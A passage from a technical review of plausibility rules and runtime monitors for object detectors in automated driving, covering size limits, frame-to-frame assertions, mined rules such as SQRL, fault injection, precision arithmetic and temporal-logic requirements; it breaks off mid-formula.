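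The perfect score for class flips is partly due to the test data, in which boxes drawn by human annotators follow an object smoothly from frame to frame and make tracking easy. A real detector's boxes jitter and sometimes disappear. The two false alarms came from objects close to each other, which a radius of zero doesn't allow for.

### Results on a real detector

Chen and colleagues then ran the monitors on the output of Faster R-CNN, which they had fine-tuned, and checked every alarm by hand. Summed over the five scenes, the results are:

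| Alarm | Confirmed | False | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal location | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| Abnormal size | 42 | 8 | 84% |
| Object loss | 486 | 79 | 86% |
| Class flip | 153 | 14 | 92% |
| All | 685 | 101 | 87% |

(The paper's introduction gives a success rate of 84%, but its own table adds up to 87%.)

The size and location rules account for only 46 of the 685 confirmed alarms, about 7%, and the other 639 came from the two rules that compare frames. Correct size alarms could be very clear. In one image, the detector labelled a traffic light as a van, and the monitor raised an alarm because no van in that region had ever been so small. In another scene, the detector labelled a bus as a truck and then as a tram. The monitor flagged the change to "tram" but not the label "truck", since KITTI puts buses and trucks in the same class.

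The counts vary a lot between scenes. One scene accounted for 25 of the 42 confirmed size alarms, and another accounted for 78 of the 153 flips. An object that flickers for several seconds can set off many alarms, so 685 alarms probably come from far fewer separate problems.

The researchers checked only the alarms, so they could measure precision but not recall. This makes it unclear why the size and location rules fired so rarely. A detector fine-tuned on KITTI may seldom draw a car of impossible size, or the limits may have been too wide to catch the cases that occurred. KITTI has ground truth for its training scenes, so counting the detector's actual size errors could settle the question.

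The rules that found the most errors were also the slowest to run. The monitors took 0.04 to 0.07 seconds per frame on average and 0.155 seconds at worst, mostly because of the tracking. The worst case is too slow for ten frames per second. Chen and colleagues suggest using a simpler tracker or giving up on a frame when time runs out.

In the 2026 journal version, Yan and colleagues call the two parts spatial and temporal abstraction. They tested the framework with open-source detectors on public datasets and report that it found most of the abnormalities of both kinds.

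### How often a correct object breaks the limits

The false alarm rate of a minimum-maximum limit can be calculated in advance. Suppose a region contains n labels of one class, and a new, correctly detected object of that class appears there. Suppose also that the sizes are exchangeable, meaning that the n + 1 objects could have turned up in any order with equal probability. Each of them is then equally likely to be the largest, so the new object is the largest with probability 1/(n + 1). It is the smallest with the same probability. In either case it lies outside the limits, so

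probability of a false alarm = 2 / (n + 1)

| Labels in the region | Correct objects outside the limits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 9 | 20% |
| 39 | 5% |
| 199 | 1% |
| 1,999 | 0.1% |

The first row covers the 112-pixel car in region B. If sizes are rounded to whole pixels, ties make the true rates slightly lower.

Small regions allow tight limits, because objects in them are at similar distances, but they also have fewer labels, which raises the false alarm rate. According to the formula, if an engineer cuts a region with 199 labels into four equal parts, each part has about 50, and the false alarm rate rises from 1% to about 4%. Adding more classes or longer sequences of frames has the same effect, because it leaves fewer labels for each limit.

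In practice the rate is likely to be higher than the formula suggests, because video frames are not independent. If the camera car follows another car for five seconds at ten frames per second, the dictionary gains 50 labels of that one vehicle, all nearly the same size. Together they provide little more information than a single label. An engineer using the formula should therefore count distinct vehicles, and eleven scenes may not contain many in each region. The formula's assumption fails altogether in a new city or with a different camera mounting.

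The formula also doesn't give how far outside the limits a correct object will fall. Many will be outside by only a pixel or two, so widening the limits slightly can prevent a good share of the false alarms. Cheng and colleagues describe such a buffer for monitors that apply minimum and maximum limits to neuron values inside the network.

Cheng and colleagues also recommend Chebyshev's inequality for those who prefer to use a mean and a standard deviation. For any distribution, at most 1/k² of the values lie more than k standard deviations from the mean. But the resulting limits can be very wide, because guaranteeing a false alarm rate of at most 1% requires a k of 10. If the cars in a region have a mean height of 55 pixels and a standard deviation of 6, the limits are −5 and 115 pixels, which would accept almost anything.

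### One wrong label

Minimum-maximum limits depend only on the smallest and largest labelled values. Suppose 199 cars in a region are between 40 and 70 pixels tall, and an annotator has labelled one lorry of 110 pixels as a car. The upper limit is then 110, and the monitor accepts every ghost car between 70 and 110 pixels. Adding thousands of correct labels would not lower the limit.

KITTI contains labelling errors. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had its 7,481 training images annotated again, with at least eleven people judging the class of each object. Counting only clear cases at least 40 pixels tall, they found 479 original labels with the wrong class (1.2%) and 2,174 badly placed boxes (5.5%). With a looser standard, the figures were 2.6% and 18.1%. *AutoVDC* (2025), which uses vision-language models to search for label errors,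 found 39 more errors in a KITTI test set, including wrongly sized boxes and a van labelled as a car.

If 1.2% of labels have the wrong class and these are spread evenly, a region with 199 labels has about a 91% chance of containing at least one. Most of these errors are harmless because the mislabelled object is a normal size for the class. Vans and lorries labelled as cars are the main concern because they are usually taller than cars.

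Missing labels have the opposite effect. Penquitt and colleagues found 60% more objects in KITTI than the original annotators labelled, partly because they included areas that KITTI deliberately leaves out. Most of the extra objects were small, partly hidden or crowded together. If small, distant cars are missing from the labels, the lower limit is too high, and the monitor raises a false alarm when the detector correctly detects such a car.

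Training labels may be less accurate than the detector's boxes they are supposed to check. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026) corrected a sample of KITTI labels by hand. The original boxes had a mean IoU of 84.7% with the corrected ones, compared with 86.9% for a trained detector's boxes.

Collecting more data therefore isn't enough to fix minimum-maximum limits. The limits are too tight when there are few labels, but a large set of labels almost certainly includes some that are wrong. The usual remedy is a quantile rule, which ignores the most extreme few per cent of labels.

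### A constant error looks like normal motion

Rules about motion can do without labels. Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving*, wrote theirs from physics. Their monitor receives the position, speed and heading of each object and considers its motion implausible in any of these cases:

- It speeds up or brakes by more than 7 m/s².
- It turns by more than 90 degrees within 0.2 seconds.
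- Its new position disagrees with the one predicted from its earlier speed and heading by more than the measurement error.

An alarm from such a rule is easy to read, for instance "pedestrian, acceleration 30 m/s², limit 7". Checking about 30 objects took 5 milliseconds on a fast processor and about 13 milliseconds on a slower one of a type that could be certified for safety functions.

Buerkle and colleagues tested the rules in CARLA, a driving simulator that supplies the true position of every object. When they added ordinary measurement noise to the positions, fewer than 5 in 1,000 checks produced a false alarm. They then injected larger errors at random moments. In the pedestrian scene, the rules caught more than 95% of sudden position errors above 0.4 m.

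But the rules caught nothing when every object was constantly reported too far away. A pedestrian reported one metre from their true position still walks at a normal speed in a normal direction, so the motion is plausible. An error of that size can place someone on the pavement when they are actually on the road. Buerkle and colleagues also found that sudden errors became harder to catch as they injected them more often, because frequent errors start to resemble a constant one.

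The results for speed follow the same pattern. If the interval between measurements is 0.1 seconds, a real object can change its speed by at most 7 × 0.1 = 0.7 m/s. With an uncertainty of 1 m/s in each of the two measurements, the smallest sudden error the rule can be sure to detect is

0.7 + √2 × 1 ≈ 2.1 m/s

In the simulation, the rules reliably caught sudden speed errors above about 2 m/s. They reliably caught constant speed errors only above 6 m/s, although Buerkle and colleagues consider an error of 3 m/s already dangerous because it is roughly the difference between a standing and a moving pedestrian.

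The monitor also compares each object with laser measurements to catch constant position errors. With a grid of 0.5 m cells, this comparison found over 90% of constant offsets of 0.7 m or more. It requires a second sensor and works reliably only when the error makes an object seem further away. The class-flip check of Chen and colleagues similarly misses constant class errors, since a van labelled as a car in every frame never changes class. The size dictionary might catch this error, but only if the van is taller than every car labelled in that region.

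### How injected errors differ from real ones

So the same rule can score over 95% or zero, depending on which errors the tester injects. Software engineers have long had this problem when they inject faults into programs to evaluate tests. *IBIR* (2020) warns of a high risk of overrating a test when the injected faults do not represent real ones. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) lists what injected faults must have in common with real ones, including the kind of change, its location, the conditions that activate it and the failure it leads to.

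Fault injection is still worth doing because the tester knows exactly how many errors there are, and so can measure recall. The hand-checked test of Chen and colleagues could not provide that. But their injected errors were a poor match for the errors the monitors later confirmed in Faster R-CNN:

| Type of error | Share of injected errors | Share of confirmed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 9% | 0.6% |
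| Size | 13% | 6% |
| Object loss | 30% | 71% |
| Class flip | 48% | 22% |

The right-hand column includes only errors that the monitors caught, so the detector's true mix of errors may differ from the mix shown there. The injection test includes no ghost detections because Chen and colleagues changed existing objects and did not add new ones. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that earlier models of perception errors may also fail to produce ghosts, and offers a framework that inserts them.

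According to *EMPERROR* (2024), real errors are also specific to a detector's architecture and weights, depend on the scene, and are often correlated among groups of objects. A detector that misses one parked car behind a hedge may well miss the whole row, whereas random injection removes cars independently. *EMPERROR* trains a model to imitate a particular detector's errors to test the software that plans the vehicle's route. The same technique could provide more realistic tests for plausibility rules.

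Another option is to corrupt the sensor data so that the detector produces errors itself. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) provides a toolkit that does this for recorded drives at four levels of severity. The levels have not yet been calibrated against real damaged sensors, so it is unclear how often a "severe" fault would occur on the road.

Penquitt and colleagues measured how much the difference between artificial and real errors can matter in the related task of finding wrong labels in datasets. Programs that had done well on artificial label errors struggled to achieve high recall and precision on the real ones in KITTI and three other datasets.

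### Precision when errors are rare

A rule's precision depends on how common errors are, so a test with injected errors can't determine it, even if those errors are perfectly realistic. The size rule of Chen and colleagues caught 47 of 50 injected errors and raised 6 false alarms, a precision of 89%. Had they injected 500 errors into otherwise similar data, the same rule would have caught about 470 and still raised 6 false alarms, a precision of 99%. With 5 injected errors, its precision would have been about 45%.

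If p is the share of boxes that are wrong, r the share of wrong boxes the rule catches and f the share of correct boxes it flags, then

precision = r · p / (r · p + f · (1 − p))

Take r = 94%, as in the injection test, and assume f = 1%. For 100,000 boxes this gives:

| Wrong boxes | Errors caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9,400 | 900 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 940 | 990 | 49% |
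| 1 in 1,000 | 94 | 999 | 9% |

The 1% false-alarm rate is an assumption. Chen and colleagues do not report how many correct boxes the monitor checked, so we can't calculate a rate from their 6 false alarms. For some monitors, 1% would be very good. The learned monitor of Yatbaz and colleagues, which has the harder task of detecting missed objects, flags about half of the frames that have no missed objects when it is set to catch 80% of the misses.

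On the real detector, 87% of the alarms were correct. This precision was possible because Faster R-CNN lost objects and changed their classes quite often. A better detector would make fewer errors, but the same rules would raise about as many false alarms, so their precision would drop.

If one box in 1,000 is wrong, the rule can flag at most about 0.09% of correct boxes for half of its alarms to be right. By the 2/(n + 1) formula, a minimum-maximum limit needs about 2,100 independent labels for each class in each region to achieve that. The original KITTI annotators labelled 39,597 objects in the training images, which is about 105 per class in each region if they are spread evenly over 54 regions and seven classes.

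## Rules tested on the mistakes detectors actually make

Rules need testing on a detector's own mistakes, because injected errors can show that a rule works as designed but not whether it is useful. Engineers can write rules after watching a detector fail, or a program can mine them from labelled data. Researchers have tested both kinds on real predictions, and the two kinds catch different errors.

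### Rules written as short programs

Programmers have long put assertions in their code. An assertion is a condition that must hold, such as "this list is not empty", and the program stops or logs a warning if it fails. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to neural networks in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*. A model assertion is a short program that takes a network's inputs and outputs and returns a number. Zero means that nothing looks wrong, and a higher number can be the count of suspicious boxes.

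The rules came from failures that people had already noticed. While building a system for analysing traffic video, the researchers saw the boxes around cars flicker in and out. An automated-driving company told them that its camera and laser scanner (LiDAR) models sometimes disagreed. For object detection they used four assertions, which look like this in simplified form:

```
flicker(vehicle, T):
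    if its box is present, then absent, then present again
       within T seconds:
        raise alarm

appear(vehicle, T):
    if its box is absent, then present, then absent again
       within T seconds:
        raise alarm

multibox(frame):
    if three vehicle boxes overlap strongly:
        raise alarm

agree(frame):
    for each LiDAR box, projected into the camera image:
        if no camera box overlaps it:
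            raise alarm
```

The "flicker" rule catches an object that the detector briefly misses, and the "appear" rule catches a box that exists only for a moment, as many ghost detections do. Both rules depend on knowing which boxes show the same vehicle, so the program gives each new box an identity that lasts as long as the box does. It can also use these identities to check that a vehicle keeps its class.

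"Multibox" needs only one frame. It relies on the fact that two cars can overlap heavily in an image if one is behind the other, but three rarely do. "Agree" needs a second sensor. The printed code loops over the LiDAR boxes, so it raises an alarm if the camera detector misses a car or the LiDAR detector reports one that isn't there, but not if the camera detector reports a nonexistent car. A second loop over the camera boxes would cover that case.

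### Fifty alarms of each kind

Kang and colleagues ran three of the assertions on SSD, a detector trained on the still photographs of COCO, while it processed video of a street at night. They tested "agree" on nuScenes, a collection of drives recorded with cameras and LiDAR, whose labelled frames are half a second apart, too far apart for "flicker". For each assertion, they drew 50 alarms at random and checked by hand whether the detector was wrong.

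| Assertion | Lines of code | Alarms where the detector was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| flicker | 18 | 96% |
| appear | 18 | 88% |
| multibox | 14 | 100% |
| agree | 11 | 98% |

(The line counts leave out shared helper functions, such as one that computes how far two boxes overlap. With these, the longest assertion has 60 lines.)

The other "flicker" and "appear" alarms came from mistakes in linking the boxes. The paper also reports 100% precision for both assertions when linking mistakes count as errors. For a runtime monitor, these alarms are false because the detector's boxes were right. The samples are also small. If all 50 alarms are correct, the true precision could be as low as about 94%, and if 44 of 50 are correct, it could be anywhere from about 76% to 94%.

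Some of the errors had high confidence scores, up to the 94th percentile of all boxes. Raising the confidence threshold enough to remove them would also have removed most of the correct boxes, so the rules add information that the detector's score lacks.

The paper measures recall only once, on human labels. Scale AI, a labelling company, had drawn 469 boxes in 1,000 random frames of the street video, and 32 of the boxes had the wrong class. An assertion that a tracked object must keep its class caught four of these errors, or 12.5%. It can't catch an error that is repeated in every frame, such as a van always labelled as a truck. Because the frames were random, many vehicles probably appeared in only one of them, so there was no second label to compare.

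### Retraining on flagged frames

An alarm can also help improve the detector. If a car's box appears in the first and third frames but not the second, a program can average the two positions and use the result as a training label. Kang and colleagues retrained SSD on 750 frames flagged by "flicker" and 250 random ones, without any human labels. Its mean average precision (mAP), a standard accuracy score from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed objects and false detections, rose from 34.4 to 49.9. Some of that gain may come from training on that street at night, since SSD had learned from photographs. On nuScenes, labels copied from the LiDAR detector raised the camera detector's mAP from 10.6 to 14.1.

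The researchers also tried sending flagged frames to human annotators. Their method favoured the assertions whose alarms had decreased most after the previous round of training. On the street video, it reached an mAP of 62 with 40% fewer labels than choosing frames at random or by low confidence. Because labels were expensive, the researchers ran each version only twice.

A detector with an mAP of 34.4 makes many mistakes, and this helps to explain why nearly every alarm was right.

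### Ranking by plausibility instead of a fixed limit

Someone has to think of each assertion, and alarms from different assertions are hard to rank against each other. Engineers at an automated-driving centre ran into both problems when they checked labels from outside suppliers. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces Fixy, a system that learns part of the rule. A person names a quantity, such as an object's volume or speed, and Fixy learns from existing labels how common each value is for each class.

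Fixy then scores a track, meaning all the boxes that show one object over time, by averaging the logarithms of these likelihoods. In the paper's example, a truck appears in two frames with volumes of 44.8 and 45.9 cubic metres and moves at 2 m/s. If the three likelihoods are 0.37, 0.39 and 0.21, the score is

(ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21) / 3 = −1.17

A score closer to zero means a more plausible track. The number matters only for ranking tracks against each other.

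Fixy finds objects that annotators have missed by running a LiDAR detector over the scene and looking for plausible tracks without any human label. The researchers searched one 15-second scene exhaustively and found 24 unlabelled objects. Fixy's ten highest-ranked suggestions for each class included 18 of them. Fixy also found a motorcycle close to the car that was visible for less than a second and that the company's own auditors had missed. In the public Lyft dataset, 32 of 46 validation scenes contained label errors. About 69% of Fixy's top ten suggestions there were real errors, compared with 39% for a hand-written assertion whose alarms the researchers had sorted by confidence. On the company's own data, the figures were 76% and 71%. An engineer who wants to derive size limits from labels could run such a search first.

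Fixy can also look for detector errors by ranking the least plausible tracks highest. On five Lyft scenes, Kang and colleagues first removed every error that "flicker", "appear" and "multibox" had found. Of Fixy's top ten suggestions among the rest, 82% were errors, compared with 42% when suggestions were boxes near the confidence threshold. Many of the errors Fixy found were tracks that had no gaps and lasted more than two frames, so they broke neither of the rules about time, but their boxes overlapped from frame to frame in an unlikely way. Size and speed therefore reveal errors that the hand-written rules miss.

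This is weaker evidence for a runtime monitor than it looks. Every scene has ten least plausible tracks, even a scene without errors, but a monitor has to decide when not to raise an alarm. Fixy also scores recorded scenes, so it can use later frames. An engineer can read its quantities, but they come with no stated limit to dispute.

### A car as wide as the street

*Do Machine Learning Models Learn Statistical Rules Inferred from Data?* (Naik, Wu and colleagues, 2023) starts from one absurd prediction by EfficientPS, at the time a leading network on the Cityscapes collection of European street scenes. EfficientPS drew a box across the full width of an image and labelled it "car". A real vehicle might brake abruptly for such a box, yet in an accuracy score it is one error among many. An engineer could easily write a rule against this error, but writing rules for every class and every kind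 of absurdity would take much longer, so Naik and colleagues built a program, SQRL, that generates them.

A person supplies only a template, with a list of classes and a list of box statistics to put into it:

class = Y ⇒ lower ≤ statistic ≤ upper

SQRL fills in every combination and sets each pair of limits so that 98% of the training boxes satisfy the rule. This makes it a quantile rule. As the researchers explain on their website, DebugML, 1% of the boxes fall outside at each end. For cars in KITTI, one result is

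class = car ⇒ 0.07 ≤ height / width ≤ 2.77

If 199 cars are labelled correctly and one lorry is mislabelled as a car, the lorry sets the upper limit under minimum-maximum limits. Cutting the top 1% removes about two labels, so the lorry no longer sets the limit. The drawback is a false alarm rate of about 2%, regardless of the number of labels.

The limits on cars are loose. The minimum height-to-width ratio of 0.07 allows a car 14 times as wide as it is tall, presumably because some labelled cars are mostly hidden, with only a thin strip visible. A box covering an entire Cityscapes image, 2,048 pixels wide and 1,024 tall, has a ratio of 0.5 and passes. The frame-wide car breaks the rule only because it is so flat. If it spans all 2,048 pixels, it must be less than 143 pixels tall. A ghost car of the same width but 200 pixels tall would pass.

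To get tighter limits, SQRL combines two statistics. It sorts the boxes of a class into four groups by one statistic, such as the height-to-width ratio, and learns separate limits for another, such as width, in each group. The six statistics are width, height, area, height-to-width ratio, horizontal position and vertical position. Each class has six rules on single statistics and 6 × 5 = 30 on ordered pairs, for a total of 36 rules per class and 252 across seven classes.

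SQRL can also discard unstable rules. It learns each rule's limits again on separate validation data, divides the overlap of the two ranges by their combined span, and drops the rule if the result is below a chosen value. For example, limits of 40 to 70 pixels from the training data and 44 to 74 from the validation data give 26 / 34 ≈ 0.76. The researchers had no such validation data for object detection and kept all 252 rules.

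### Thirty-six rules for one box

Each rule rejects 2% of the correct training boxes by design, and every detected car has to satisfy 36 rules. On average, a correct box breaks 36 × 0.02 = 0.72 of them. The share of correct boxes that break at least one depends on how far the rules overlap:

- If all 36 rules reject the same boxes, it is 2%.
- If the rules are independent, it is 1 − 0.98³⁶ ≈ 52%.
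- If no box breaks more than one rule, it is 36 × 2% = 72%.

The paper does not give the actual share. There must be some overlap, because area and ratio are both calculated from width and height. Even so, a monitor that raised an alarm at every violation could easily flag a large share of the correct boxes.

One remedy is to make each rule more lenient. To guarantee a total below 2%, each rule may reject only 2% / 36 ≈ 0.056% of correct boxes, or one box in 3,600 at each end. Since the paired rules split each class into four groups, a class would need about 14,400 labels before the limits excluded even one label at each end of each group. SQRL learned its rules from 855 KITTI images. With so little data, such lenient limits become minimum-maximum limits again, which one mislabelled lorry can widen. This already happens at 98% for rare classes with fewer than about 400 labels, because each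 group then has fewer than 100 labels and 1% of a group is less than one label.

Another remedy is to raise an alarm only if a box breaks several rules. If the rules were independent, 3.5% of correct boxes would break three or more and 0.6% would break four or more. The actual figures are higher because the rules overlap, so one odd measurement can break several at once. An engineer can choose how many broken rules should raise an alarm by running the rules on correct boxes that SQRL has not used and counting the violations for each box.

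### A width limit larger than the image

Naik and colleagues print one of their car rules in full. It allows these widths:

| Height / width | Width in pixels | Upper limit as share of 2,048 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.81 | 20.22 to 1,655.17 | 81% |
| 0.81 to 1.16 | 14.4 to 614.24 | 30% |
| 1.16 to 1.53 | 12.8 to 423.81 | 21% |
| 1.53 or more | 3.2 to 242.88 | 12% |

The rule comes from KITTI, whose images are about 1,242 pixels wide, or 1,280 in the version used to train EfficientPS, so no box in them can be 1,655 pixels wide. The software seems to have enlarged the images to 2,048 pixels, the width of Cityscapes images, before SQRL measured the boxes. That would be an enlargement of 1.6 times from 1,280, and the lower limits of 3.2, 12.8 and 14.4 are exactly 2, 8 and 9 times 1.6.

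It may have stretched their height even more. If the four groups are equally large, half of the car boxes have a ratio above 1.16. Yet by the dimensions Fang and colleagues report, the average KITTI car has a ratio of 0.93 seen from behind and 0.39 from the side. Stretching a KITTI image from 384 to 1,024 rows would multiply every ratio by 1.67, turning a true ratio of 0.70 into 1.16. If this inference from the printed numbers is right, the limits describe distorted cars, and applying them to undistorted images will cause extra false alarms.

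Read literally, the rule catches a flat car box only if it covers more than 81% of the image's width. It therefore catches the frame-wide car but misses a ghost car half as wide as the image. The limits are more useful for squarer boxes, which may cover at most 30%. The printed rule also ignores position, so it can accept a car 600 pixels wide on the horizon. Others of the 36 rules combine size with vertical position. They resemble the ground rule derived from camera geometry, but their limits hold only for cameras mounted like KITTI's.

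### How often a violation is an error

One of the rules that combine size with position limits the vertical position of a person's box according to its area. A box smaller than 4,172 square pixels must be between rows 303 and 514, and a box of 47,796 square pixels or more must be between rows 407 and 764. Naik and colleagues report that 92% of the predictions that broke this rule were errors.

That is a good result, but the researchers chose this rule as an example after looking for the rules most closely linked to errors, using a simple classifier trained to predict errors from rule violations. Out of 252 rules, a few will do well partly by luck, so this one would have to be tested on new images to show how much of the 92% remains.

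If the rule flags 2% of correct person boxes, as designed, and 92% of its alarms are right, then at least 19% of the detector's person boxes must have been wrong. The rule must flag 11.5 wrong boxes for every correct one, so the wrong boxes it flags equal 23% of the number of all correct person boxes. With a detector that gets 1% of its boxes wrong, only about a third of the same rule's alarms would be right, even if the rule caught every error.

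Some alarms on "correct" boxes are reasonable. In one of the paper's examples, a detector's box for one person covers almost two people. It overlaps enough with the ground-truth box around one of them to pass the usual IoU threshold of 0.5, but it breaks a rule on the height-to-width ratio. A tester who used IoU alone would count the resulting alarm as false.

The total number of violations is less informative than the best single rule. Naik and colleagues counted the rules that EfficientPS broke in each image:

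| Test images | Violations | Rules broken per image | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (200) | 1,561 | 7.80 | 44.23 |
| Cityscapes (500) | 7,673 | 15.34 | 56.15 |
| Cityscapes with artificial heavy rain (500) | 8,108 | 16.21 | 25.49 |

Much of the KITTI count may be false alarms. The original KITTI labels contain about 5.3 objects per image. If each object has a correct box, then at 0.72 broken rules per box, these boxes alone break about 5.3 × 0.72 ≈ 3.8 rules per image. Penquitt and colleagues found 60% more objects than the original labels contain, which raises the estimate to 6.1 of the 7.8 broken rules observed per image.

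The two Cityscapes rows are the fairest comparison, because the rain is added to the same kind of scene. Rain more than halved the detector's mAP but increased violations by only 6%. A likely reason is that detectors miss more objects in heavy rain, and the rules check only the boxes a detector outputs.

Violations doubled from KITTI to Cityscapes, although mAP was higher. Naik and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the predictions became less consistent with the training data. But the rules' limits come from another camera, so correct Cityscapes boxes may also violate them. Running the 252 rules on Cityscapes' own ground truth would show how much of the increase is unrelated to the detector.

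### Adjusting the detector to satisfy the rules

SQRL can also use the rules to change the detector while it processes new images, a technique called test-time adaptation. It requires no labels for those images. The program works in four steps:

1. It runs the detector and checks the predictions against the rules.
2. It computes a penalty for each broken rule, which grows with the distance from the limits up to a maximum of 1.
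3. It averages the penalties over all the rules.
4. It adjusts the batch normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network, to reduce that average, and then repeats the process.

On the rainy images, this adaptation cut violations by 31.4% and raised mAP from 25.49 to 27.01. The best competing method, which did not use rules, reached 25.70. The benefit was smaller in clear weather. On Cityscapes, violations fell by 6.1% and mAP rose from 56.15 to 56.91, while a competing method reached 57.13 but barely changed the number of violations. On KITTI, adaptation had almost no effect.

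The fall in violations is weak evidence by itself, because the program was trained to reduce them. The rise in mAP is independent evidence, but it is only 1.5 points. Adaptation also weakens the rules as a safeguard. If the predicted size of a nonexistent car shrinks until it just fits the limits, the false detection no longer triggers an alarm.

Engineers can instead enforce rules during the original training. *ROAD-Waymo* (2024) did this with hand-written requirements on road users, their actions and their locations. Accuracy improved without extra labels, but training took about 2.75 times as long.

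### Hand-written and mined rules in newer systems

The hand-written assertions compare frames, sensors or several boxes, whereas the templates used for mining limit each rule to a single box. SQRL can calculate that a car's ratio should be at least 0.07, but it can't produce the "flicker" assertion because none of its templates compares two frames. Comparing frames also produced most of the confirmed alarms in the test by Chen and colleagues. Mining is better for setting thresholds, which engineers would otherwise have to guess for every class.

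Learned monitors seem to gain less from extra frames. When set to catch 95% of the frames with missed objects, the monitor of Yatbaz and colleagues wrongly flagged 82.6% of the other frames using one frame at a time and 77.4% using eight. Even when set to catch only half of the misses, its best version flagged 23.9% of the other frames. Missed objects are harder to catch than most of the targets in the assertion tests, so we can't conclude from these numbers that rules would do better at the same task.

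SSD dates from 2016 and EfficientPS from about 2020, but flicker is still a problem. *Albireo* (2026), a system for detecting objects in video on small devices, keeps a known object for up to two frames when no box matches it, provided its last match had a confidence of at least 0.5. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) likewise requires confirmation over several frames before it reports an event, because single-frame detections caused too many false alarms. These systems apply roughly the same conditions as "flicker" and "appear", but they correct the output without reporting the errors, so an engineer would have to log the repairs to know how often the detector fails.

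Size limits have fared worse. *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models* (2025) combines several networks and learns rules for when to distrust each of them:

network i reports class c and a warning sign is present ⇒ suspect an error

A further rule forbids conflicting classes for one object. The warning sign can be something a person understands, but *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (2026), which applies the same scheme to newer networks, uses a learned estimate of the error probability. According to the paper, an advantage of the method is that it needs no expected sizes or other knowledge of the scene, so it can be used in new surroundings unchanged. The rule against conflicting classes is still readable, but an engineer can no longer see why the system flagged a possible error.

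No one seems to have counted yet how often a 2026 detector breaks a fixed set of readable rules, or how many of those violations are errors. Newer detectors probably predict fewer cars as wide as the frame. Whether a 2% false alarm rate per rule is tolerable depends on how many fewer they predict.

### Whether 252 rules are still readable

Each of SQRL's rules is readable on its own, but the full set would take a long time to review. A rule on one statistic has two limits and a paired rule has eight, which makes 252 limits per class and 1,764 in total. Checking one limit a minute would take more than 29 hours, and the review would have to be repeated for every new camera.

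Naik and colleagues argue that harmful coincidences in the data rarely meet the 98% requirement. Dogs are often photographed outdoors, but not 98% of the time. The requirement doesn't filter out properties that all the training images share, such as camera height, and a reviewer would have to know which of the 1,764 limits depend on that height.

A smaller set of rules could catch most of the same errors. Four numbers define a box, so many of the 36 rules for a class check nearly the same thing. An engineer could keep and review only the few rules whose violations on new data most often turn out to be errors.

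Such a review is worthwhile because even the published rules contain slips that a careful reader can find. The paper joins the four width ranges for cars with "or", while DebugML joins them with "and". With "and", a car's ratio would have to be both below and above 0.81, so every car would trigger an alarm.

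## Rules about time and driving conditions, tested over whole drives

The "flicker" assertion is an 18-line program, and each additional rule about time needs its own program. Engineers with many such rules can instead write them as formulas in a temporal logic, a notation with fixed operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". One program can then check every formula.

### From a sentence to a formula

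"Detect pedestrians reliably" is useless as a rule, because it gives no distance, time or limit. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, turn it into a condition that a program can check:

always ((distance < 30 m and class = pedestrian) ⇒ eventually within 0.1 s (confidence > 0.8))

Signal temporal logic (STL) describes how measured quantities change over time. "Always" means at every moment of the recording. "Eventually within 0.1 s" means at least once in the next 0.1 seconds. In papers, the two operators usually appear as G (globally) and F (finally).

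The program checks the condition before the arrow in every frame. If a pedestrian is within 30 m, it looks for a frame in the next 0.1 seconds where the confidence is above 0.8. At 25 frames per second, that covers the current frame and the next two. The confidence can therefore drop for two frames without breaking the rule, but the monitor may need two more frames to determine whether the rule holds.

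STL can also give a number, called robustness, for how much a rule is met or broken by. For a single limit, robustness is the margin, here confidence minus 0.8. "Eventually" takes the largest margin in its time window, and "always" takes the smallest value over the whole recording. A negative result means the rule is broken.

Yang and Wang describe a pedestrian whose confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames while a mailbox partly hid them. At 25 frames per second, the calculation would be:

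| Frame | Confidence | Margin | Largest margin in this and the next two frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.60 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The smallest value in the last column is −0.20, so the rule fails for this pedestrian by 0.20. If the dip had lasted only two frames, the robustness would have been 0.15. Robustness is harder to interpret when a rule combines metres with confidence scores, because a margin of 0.2 means something different for each. Engineers have to rescale the quantities first.

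### Logics for objects that come and go

STL needs a fixed list of signals, but the number of objects in a camera image keeps changing. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) point out in *PerceMon* that STL can't handle arbitrarily many objects per frame or compare objects in different frames.

Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) solves this by adding "for every object" and "there is an object". A formula can refer to an object's tracking identity, class and confidence. It can also store the time when an object is selected and compare the object's later state with its state at that time. This is enough to express the rule that a car must keep its class.

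TQTL can't express rules about space, such as that an object must not jump across the image. Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL) adds rules about the overlap, area and distance of boxes. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) introduced STPL with a tool that checks recorded data. PerceMon checks formulas in a closely related logic while the system is running.

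### A vanishing pedestrian in six frames

Suppose the requirement is that a pedestrian seen nearby may not vanish without leaving the frame. To turn this into a formula, an engineer has to define three words:

- "Nearby" can mean a box at least 126 pixels tall, the height of a 1.75 m person at 10 m from the KITTI camera.
- "Leaving the frame" can mean that the box was within 50 pixels of the left or right edge.
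- "Vanish" can mean that no box in the next frame overlaps the old one.

The formula, a simplified version of one by Hekmatnejad and colleagues, is then:

```
always, for every object a in the current frame:
    class(a) = pedestrian
    and height(a) ≥ 126
    and left(a) > 50 and right(a) < image width − 50
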